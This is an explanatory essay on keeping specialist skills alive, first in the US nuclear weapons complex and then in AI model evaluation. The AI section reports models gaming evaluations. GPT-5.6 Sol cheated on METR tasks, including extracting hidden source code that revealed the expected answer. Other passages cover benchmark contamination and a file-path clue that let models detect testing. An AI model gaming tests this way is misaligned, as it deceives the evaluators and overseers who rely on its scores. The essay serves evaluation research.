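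Los Alamos has recently tried putting TITANS material and homework online, and it plans to add recorded lectures. The instructor and students in the first trial liked the change. Recordings also matter more as the teachers change. Veterans of the Nevada tests taught the course when McNamara sat in on it in 1999, but a person who joined the laboratory at 27 in the year of the last test is now 61.

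Other courses are shorter or serve different trades. Sandia has a one-year programme for engineers and scientists that combines study with work. In 2005 the Nevada site was developing classes in which engineers who had built instruments for underground tests would teach junior staff. Los Alamos began an introductory course on nuclear weapons in 2019, and about 4,000 employees have attended. It lasts only a few days and is meant to explain the laboratory's mission and history, not to train specialists.

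It is hard to say how much any of this teaches. The Defense Science Board (2008), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, thought the toughest test of a workforce would be to design and manufacture a completely new weapon that met its original military requirements, cost and schedule. Nobody had done that since the early 1990s. A laboratory could more easily compare the predictions of TITANS graduates with those of colleagues who never took the course. But the course is voluntary, so the graduates might do better only because the keenest designers enrolled.

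### Mentors and retirees

Mentoring can pass on knowledge that nobody has written down, but unlike an archive it reaches only a few people at a time. The plants and laboratories told GAO that they organised it in several ways. Y-12 paired each new employee in its programme with a senior one for the first six months, while the newcomer rotated through several jobs. At Savannah River, scientists and engineers who had reached a certain level had to mentor newer staff to be considered for further promotion. The Chiles Commission had found that senior staff often lacked time to teach, and this requirement gave them a personal reason to do it.

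Livermore had experienced staff, including retirees, reanalyse past nuclear tests with younger colleagues. Its managers said the exercises had sometimes given the whole programme new insights. If so, the exercises added to the laboratory's knowledge as well as preserving it, though the managers had an obvious interest in describing their programme favourably.

A newer program at Los Alamos recruits people who have just finished a bachelor's degree. They work alongside the operators of a large X-ray machine used for weapons experiments, and learn to run it before they apply to graduate school. David Moir, a physicist who came to the laboratory 54 years ago, proposed the program because he feared a shortage of qualified applicants. It took three people in its first year and four in its second. One has already left for graduate school, and the laboratory hopes he will come back.

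In early 2021, Werber, Klotz and colleagues reported in the RAND study *Is the National Nuclear Enterprise Workforce Postured to Modernize the Triad?* that most efforts to pass on knowledge across the nuclear workforce were small. NNSA sometimes paid a departing employee and the replacement to overlap in the same job. NNSA and the Navy also kept some retirees with security clearances as advisers, especially on older systems. One interviewee wanted to teach more people at once, perhaps with videos or training events. But a learner watching a video can't ask why his own work has gone wrong, and whoever makes the video has to guess in advance what he won't know.

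### Design work done partly for practice

The Defense Science Board considered real work the only proven way to sustain unusual skills. It argued that designing a weapon involves trading one risk against another, while people who maintain an old weapon inherit choices others made decades ago. They may become very good at maintenance without ever making such trade-offs themselves.

The board also thought the government had paid too much attention to the loss of nuclear tests. Relatively few technical staff had ever worked on a test. Most had worked in the continuous cycle of designing, making and inspecting new weapons, and learned whether they were competent from ordinary product tests at the plants. When new production stopped, they lost their main source of practice. Refurbishing old warheads replaced only part of that practice, and the work came irregularly. By the board's count, about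 seven years passed between the end of new production and the start of production on the first major refurbishment, and another seven before the second. The board thought a steady workload from year to year mattered as much as a large one.

The weapons complex studied the Reliable Replacement Warhead partly to give its workers practice. Congress cut off funding before anyone manufactured the warhead, so designers got more practice than machinists. The board wanted to continue such work on a smaller scale, with paper designs, some prototypes and limited fabrication. It wanted the government to state explicitly that it was not committed to full production. The board also recommended having competing teams check the same refurbished weapon, as the laboratories had done for the W76.

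Congress adopted a similar idea when it created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2016. The programme is supposed to exercise all the abilities needed to conceive, design, make and field a nuclear weapon, and to pass them on to newer staff. Because it is a standing programme, staff can practise without waiting for a president to order a new warhead. Much of the work is classified, so it is hard for outsiders to judge what participants have learned.

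Los Alamos National Laboratory calls the W93 the country's first new weapon in nearly 30 years, so it may eventually provide the tough test that the board described. If the W93 is late or expensive, though, it will be hard to tell whether its designers were at fault, because unfinished plants could also delay it.

Experiments also give people practice, provided they happen often enough. In September 2025 Los Alamos used one of its accelerators to take rapid images of a plutonium sample for the first time since 2007. One of the lead scientists had been working towards it since 2016. Another experiment, at the X-ray facility, began in 2017 and took eight years to carry out, through a pandemic, staff changes and equipment trouble. Like the old nuclear tests, such experiments bring many specialists together on one job. But someone who spends eight years on one experiment will complete only four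 or five in a career. (The X-ray facility itself gets more practice than this suggests, since the experiment was its 84th of the kind.)

None of this keeps a production line running. The best example of continued production in the Defense Science Board's report comes from outside the weapons complex. The Navy proposed to keep making motors for its Trident missile at a rate of 12 a year, which would preserve skills that people had once expected to disappear as early as 2012. Continued production keeps equipment and suppliers in use along with the workers, which a design team can't do by building a single prototype in a laboratory workshop.

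### Three assessments

Three outside reviews have judged whether the workforce is healthy. They covered different people and had different kinds of evidence.

| Review | Whom it covered | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2005 | Contractors' critically skilled staff at eight sites | Staffing records for 2000–03; interviews with 20 programme managers | Recruitment and retention "generally effective" |
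| Defense Science Board, 2008 | Nuclear specialists across defence, energy, intelligence and homeland security | Briefings, site visits, data requests; survey with 8,266 replies | Present expertise generally good, future doubtful |
| Werber and colleagues, 2021 | Mostly federal technical and acquisition staff | Documents, budgets, census data; 27 interviews | Better than a decade earlier, but short of people with experience |

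The contractors classified 10,186 people as critically skilled in 2003. GAO found that about 4 per cent of such staff left each year and that only 2 per cent of the posts were vacant at any point in 2003. The five sites that could supply full hiring figures for 2000 to 2003 hired 2,122 critically skilled people and lost 1,094 over that period. Nearly all of the 20 managers thought their site had the people it needed for its current mission and could keep them.

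These figures measure how well the sites filled their posts. Y-12, for example, hired 543 critically skilled people over the four years and lost 278, while its engineers were still trying to relearn how to make Fogbank. The hiring figures were probably correct, but a new chemist fills a vacancy even if nobody at the plant has ever made the material. The sites also reported that people needed two or three years to become critically skilled, much less than a weapon designer needs.

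Three years later, a Defense Science Board task force chaired by Henry Chiles graded progress on each of his commission's twelve recommendations and reached a gloomier verdict. It found progress in replacing essential staff, training, and using former employees, but called the national commitment to the work "weak". The weapons complex was hiring about 600 people a year, half the 1,200 the commission had thought necessary. The laboratories accounted for 316 of them, close to the commission's figure of 350, so most of the shortfall was at the plants and the Nevada site. Retirements had been slower than the commission projected, which made the gap less urgent.

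The board's survey results were more favourable than its conclusions. Staff were generally more positive than in the commission's survey, most clearly at the production plants, and 74 per cent of respondents would recommend their organisation as a good place to work. Attitudes about the future had worsened at Los Alamos and Livermore, which were facing layoffs. Only 42 per cent of those invited replied, and organisations had chosen whom to invite in different ways, so comparisons between them are rough.

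Most of the disagreement between the two reviews arises because they addressed different questions. GAO examined whether contractors could find and keep enough people to maintain old warheads under the existing programme. The board's task force had to consider whether the country would still have the necessary skills in 2020, including those for designing and producing new weapons. It judged existing expertise to be generally of high quality but said it could not assess the ability to take a new weapon through the whole cycle, because nobody had done so for over 15 years. It also found fewer than two dozen designers who had taken part in a nuclear test. A well-staffed complex could do its present job competently while losing skills that the job did not use.

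The RAND study had the least time and the least data. The Pentagon wanted results in 90 days, and NNSA and the armed services could not always provide basic information such as staff numbers. Werber and colleagues found that hiring, training and morale had improved notably over the previous decade. They also found an "age bathtub" among federal staff, with many people near retirement, many with very little experience and few in between. The Chiles Commission had worried about a shortage of young people, but by 2021 they had joined the workforce. If the contractors' workforce had a similar gap in the middle, it was partly a delayed effect of the hiring cuts of the 1990s, since a 25-year-old whom a laboratory turned away in 1996 would have been 50 in 2021.

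One person interviewed for the study said that modernising weapons and sustaining old ones attract different types of people and require different skills. NNSA's weapons budget was due to rise by about 60 per cent between 2019 and 2025, to almost $16 billion. Contractors would do most of the extra work, but the study covered them only briefly.

### New staff and an unsettled year

The RAND study focuses on federal employees, who mostly supervise contractors. In February 2025 the Department of Energy dismissed some NNSA employees who were still on probation, then reversed nearly all the dismissals within days. The press reported more than 300 dismissals, while the department said there were fewer than 50. In October, during a government shutdown, NNSA furloughed about 1,400 federal employees and kept fewer than 400 at work.

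The furloughs themselves probably eroded little skill, because people do not forget how to oversee a construction project in a few weeks. The greater risk is that some of those affected will take jobs elsewhere. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, who are supposed to learn from colleagues about to retire.

Successful recruitment at Los Alamos has made it harder to mentor staff and pass on knowledge, according to Brian Albright, a senior physicist there. He told the magazine that more than half of the staff had worked at the laboratory for fewer than five years. If every newcomer spent six months beside an experienced colleague, as at Y-12, Los Alamos would not have enough experienced staff to teach them all at once, even though its rapid hiring looks very healthy by the measures used in 2005.

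Albright also said that journal publication rates had fallen even though the technical workforce was the largest in the laboratory's history. Senior scientists are studying why. New staff may not be ready to publish, the laboratory may be doing more classified or production work, or experienced people may be publishing less because they are spending their time passing on their skills.

### Who gains from a warning?

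A sceptic can fairly point out that the people who warn of lost skills tend to benefit from the proposed remedy. Missile manufacturers told the Defense Science Board that only funded programmes could preserve their expertise, and the board then recommended more design work, which would bring money to the laboratories and their suppliers. The 1999 and 2008 reviews also had the same chairman, which makes their agreement less persuasive. A Pentagon office responsible for nuclear programmes commissioned the RAND study, and Frank Klotz, who co-wrote it, had run NNSA from 2014 to 2018.

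GAO had no stake in whether its findings were reassuring, but its staffing figures came from the contractors, whose bonuses depended partly on how well they met targets for critical skills. The auditors checked how the contractors collected the data but did not test whether any individual could do the work.

GAO's audit of the Fogbank delay is still the best independent evidence of a real loss of know-how. But the weapons complex finished refurbishing the W76 in 2018 and completed a large upgrade of the W88 in 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory described much of the W88 work as entirely new to its staff. Both results are evidence against a general decline in skills, and Fogbank does not show that the complex needs new kinds of warhead to stay in practice. The Defense Science Board accepted that if new designs remained politically unacceptable, the government should at least provide a continuous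 programme of refurbishment.

### Choosing what to practise

Archives are the easiest remedy to justify on cost. A laboratory pays once to scan a document and can keep the copy for decades, though it must keep paying for storage and for people who can explain the contents. But archives preserve only what someone knew to record, and no one would have known to record the role of the impurity in Fogbank.

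Regular practice also preserves habits that nobody has described and, when a production line keeps running, conditions that nobody has noticed. This practice costs money every year, and the complex cannot afford to run every old process. The strongest candidates for regular practice are processes that take years to learn, that the stockpile will need again, and whose failures would be hard to detect by inspection. For the rest, good records and stored samples may be enough if there is an early trial run before anyone promises a delivery date.

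Even then, managers can easily cut practice, as NNSA did with the Fogbank pilot trials. The Navy's production of 12 motors a year is somewhat protected from such cuts because the motors can be used.

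## Keeping AI evaluation skill alive if the work slows

Testing AI models is a much younger trade than designing warheads, but it also relies partly on skill that nobody has fully written down. An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, often with tools such as a command line, and runs it inside a scaffold, a program that lets it work through a task step by step. A scorer, which may be a program, a person or another model, marks the result. Evaluators call a shared set of tasks a benchmark. Companies use the scores when deciding whether to release a model, and governments use them to judge its risks.

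An evaluation's tasks, scaffold and scoring rules are explicit knowledge, and anyone with the files can copy them. Testing models and judging the results also takes evaluation craft, a practical skill that the files don't contain. An evaluator has to draw out what the model can do, read the record of what it did, notice when a task is broken or the model has cheated, and decide what the score means.

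AI work has not slowed as of late 2026. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has more models to test than it can handle. In its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it may measure some models late or skip them. In July 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that an international network of evaluators had met in Seoul to work on best practice. The question is therefore what evaluators would lose if progress, funding or interest fell for several years.

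### Drawing out ability and reading transcripts

A badly prompted model can look much weaker than it is. Evaluators try different prompts, tools and scaffolds to get its best performance, a process called elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes this work as "part science, part craft" and says that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. It cites research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have. The institute wrote a checklist for its staff, but left the more intuitive and creative parts to evolving norms within the team.

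Even a written rule can require this kind of judgment. METR (2024) advised evaluators to correct "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and do not reflect a real limit on the model, but to leave real failures uncorrected in the final test. Someone has to decide whether the fix for each failure is obvious.

Evaluators often find the reason for a failure in the transcript, the full record of a model's messages and actions. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a study of 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks by agents built on nine models. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10 per cent of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30 per cent. Those attempts would count as failures in a pass rate, though they show little about whether the agent could do the task.

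Nobody can read thousands of novels' worth of transcripts, so an evaluator needs a sense of where to look. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest checking, for example, successes that took suspiciously few steps and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They add that much of what people know about reading transcripts exists mainly in blog posts and internal reports. They are well placed to know, since many of them work at UK AISI, METR or CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

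Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, used similar clues to check τ-Bench Airline, a test in which a model plays an airline's customer service agent. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. AI models helped to flag suspect tasks, and the researchers checked each one by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors, including nine in which the answer key was inconsistent with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. An agent's score was the share of tasks it could be relied on to solve five times out of five. When the researchers excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Because their search started from failures, it was less likely to find tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill.

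### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (METR, 2026). It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold, and the estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating.

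| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test, or uses a strategy that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one fairly clear case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In other cases, an evaluator may have to know what the task's author expected but did not spell out. METR also thought the exact wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats.

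None of the three treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The resulting figures vary widely. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest came to nearly seven working weeks.

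METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. The post explains this reasoning, so a newcomer could learn a good deal from it, but reading it cannot teach anyone to recognise an unfamiliar trick in a long transcript. A later archive that listed only "11.3 hours" would not show that there had been a problem.

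### The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

Broken tasks can also get past experts. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real fix to open-source software. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second review, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description.

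OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so this percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 per cent. A model that solved everything except those would score about 84 per cent, and the best score had already reached 80.9 per cent.

The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of fixing the problem. In one case, the tests rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. The programmer who wrote the original fix knew the name. Collins would probably have called this mismatched salience, and the first reviewers missed it too.

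OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one problem referred to a detail from the software's later release notes. If a developer carefully removed such material from the training data, the model's score would probably fall with no loss of programming ability. Similarly, Y-12's more thorough cleaning spoiled Fogbank by removing an impurity it had depended on.

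OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with problems its models failed, but it also reported contamination that had raised its own scores. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30 per cent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. If the report is right, even people who had just studied the old flaws could not easily spot similar ones in the replacement.

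### What a lull could take away

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) draws on Collins's work on tacit knowledge to study what people prefer in AI output, and argues that no fixed list of criteria fully captures the quality it stands for. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that evaluators should state their assumptions, for example that a model which fails a simple stand-in task could not do the dangerous real one. It adds that justifying such an assumption is likely to require significant knowledge of the threat.

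Both works concern evaluation as people practise it now. Applying the weapons lessons to a future lull is an inference that nobody can check yet, because the field is too young to have been through a long one. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams, which the institute has been building only since November 2023. The field's youth is also a reason not to exaggerate the danger. A weapon designer needed perhaps ten years to train fully, but hardly anyone has been evaluating advanced AI models for that long, so a new team could probably relearn the craft much faster.

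The damage would depend on what slowed down. If funding fell while models kept improving, evaluators would leave just as their old tests became too easy. If progress stopped but companies kept using existing models, evaluators might come to know those models better, as the weapons laboratories did with ageing warheads. The closest match to Fogbank would be a general slump followed by a sudden revival, when new staff would have to rely on old files to test unfamiliar models.

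### Carrying over the weapons lessons

A small team could keep evaluation skills alive through a slump by running complete evaluations, from choosing prompts to publishing a judgment, on whatever new models appeared. This would cost far less than keeping a plant open. But evaluators learn from the models they test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, and a team that had seen only models that cheated less would have had less practice at catching it. If models stopped changing, the team might become expert in only a fixed set of tricks. Managers could make the practice harder by secretly breaking some tasks and checking whether anyone noticed. This would also test the evaluators' skill, as nuclear tests did for weapon designers until 1992.

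Rerunning old evaluations is the most promising of the lessons, because METR has already shown what it can reveal. In January 2026 METR (2026) announced that it had moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system developed by UK AISI. It ran the same tasks on both systems with five models, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on Vivaria. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect. METR suspected the scaffold, including its prompts, but did not identify the detail responsible. The results had depended slightly on something in Vivaria that its builders had not noticed. The difference nearly disappeared on METR's revised set of tasks.

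METR could see this effect because it changed one thing at a time, whereas Y-12 had to change nearly everything at once. But METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend, and GPT-2 and other very old models needed major changes to the software around them. METR also reviewed its tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

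Repeating an evaluation exactly will not expose a condition that is the same in every run. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, in which error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", so a model could infer that it was being tested. Repeating the test would have reproduced this clue, which researchers noticed only later.

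UK AISI's working group on elicitation, part of what it calls a community of practice, is perhaps the nearest published equivalent to Y-12's pairing of newcomers with veterans. Evaluators can also store exact transcripts, a teaching aid that weapon designers lacked. A newcomer could judge a few hundred transcripts alone, compare the answers with a veteran's, and ask about each disagreement. The conversation would matter more than the answers, because a veteran's verdict does not show what she noticed. Similarly, *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) argues that when AI systems learn by observing professionals, any finite set of observations is consistent with many different ways of thinking.

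A list of former evaluators to recall, like the reserve the Chiles Commission proposed for weapons workers, would have one advantage in AI, because a returning evaluator could rerun the old test on a rented computer. A blog post for programmers, tianpan.co's *The Prompt Engineer Who Quietly Became Your Only Eval Set Reader* (2026), describes what happens without such help. The person who owns a scoring guide answers questions about it in five minutes, but after that person leaves, the team spends two weeks working out what to ask first. These times are illustrative, not measured.

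The list would have its own problems, because many former evaluators would probably join the companies whose models they used to test, and some of their knowledge would be confidential. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before METR published it. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result.

Upkeep also needs its own budget, because managers under pressure will put new models ahead of old tests, just as NNSA moved money from the Fogbank pilot line to more urgent work. Donors have paid to build tests, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that the British and American institutes used several benchmarks from one of its grant programmes to test models before release. But a grant to build a benchmark does not necessarily pay anyone to repair it. Few academic groups could afford an audit like the one of SWE-bench,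 which required at least 828 separate reviews for 138 problems.

Kirgis and colleagues blame the neglect of transcript reading on its cost and on a lack of accountability for skipping it. They also want a public register of each benchmark's known faults. It would have helped them, because they discovered after finishing their analysis that another group had already found many of the same errors in τ-Bench Airline.

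### How AI evaluation differs from weapons work

A donor might reasonably object to maintaining tests that current models already pass, and this objection is stronger for AI than for warheads. The W76 stayed in service, so the old way of making Fogbank was still useful decades later. By contrast, METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and in its February progress report it considered the new set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of it (METR, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024) warned beginners that many of its recommendations might change quickly.

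Preserving the tricks for prompting a 2026 model would therefore probably waste money, but other evaluation skills seem to last longer. METR was separating spurious failures from real ones in 2024, and Kirgis and colleagues were doing much the same in 2026 with far more capable models. A team with little money should keep the habit of finding out why a model failed or succeeded, and not try to preserve the prompts.

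Evaluators can copy much more than a weapons plant can. They can store exact copies of code, transcripts and openly released model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), including features nobody has noticed. An archive of Fogbank documents could not capture unnoticed features of the material. Closed models are the main exception, because outsiders cannot rerun one after its owner withdraws it. An archived test may also be incomplete if a closed model scored it. Dubois and colleagues advise rechecking an automated transcript reader whenever the model behind it changes.

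Feedback is also fast. A nuclear test could take years to prepare, but an evaluator can change a prompt and rerun a short task the same day, so a new team could get through its early failures quickly. Quick results help people learn what raises a score, but they are less help in learning what the score means, and they can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified rejected correct programs for eighteen months before OpenAI published its audit. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its own statistical model, and correcting it cut the time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

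Much of the knowledge in AI evaluation is public, which could never be true of weapons work. METR releases its analysis code and data, UK AISI helped build a free tool for reading transcripts, and NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has encouraged evaluators to share the cases of cheating they find. But AI companies train models on public material, so OpenAI wants developers to write more tests in private. Keeping a test private helps protect it from contamination, but it also means fewer outsiders can learn from the test or find its faults. AI evaluation may end up with some of the secrecy that made weapons skills hard to pass on.

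AI systems might also hold part of the skill. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* discusses AI tools that help find and fix cheating. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used such a tool and discovered, after it had finished running the official agent for one benchmark, that the agent contained examples from that benchmark. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited interview transcripts under written rules that required a verbatim quotation for every claim about them, and a model from another company independently labelled the same material. A model does not retire or forget, although its owner may withdraw it. During a slump, it could read transcripts that evaluators lacked the staff to read.

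In the more careful of these projects, people still checked the machines' work. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed every suspect task themselves, and the leaderboard's researchers examined a sample of the flagged transcripts. If the people who can do this leave, evaluators will face the problem that worried Robert, a weapon designer at Los Alamos: who would certify the experts? An institute could have its experienced staff label a set of transcripts by hand and test each new AI reader on it. The set would gradually become less useful, because it could include only the kinds of cheating that somebody had already caught.
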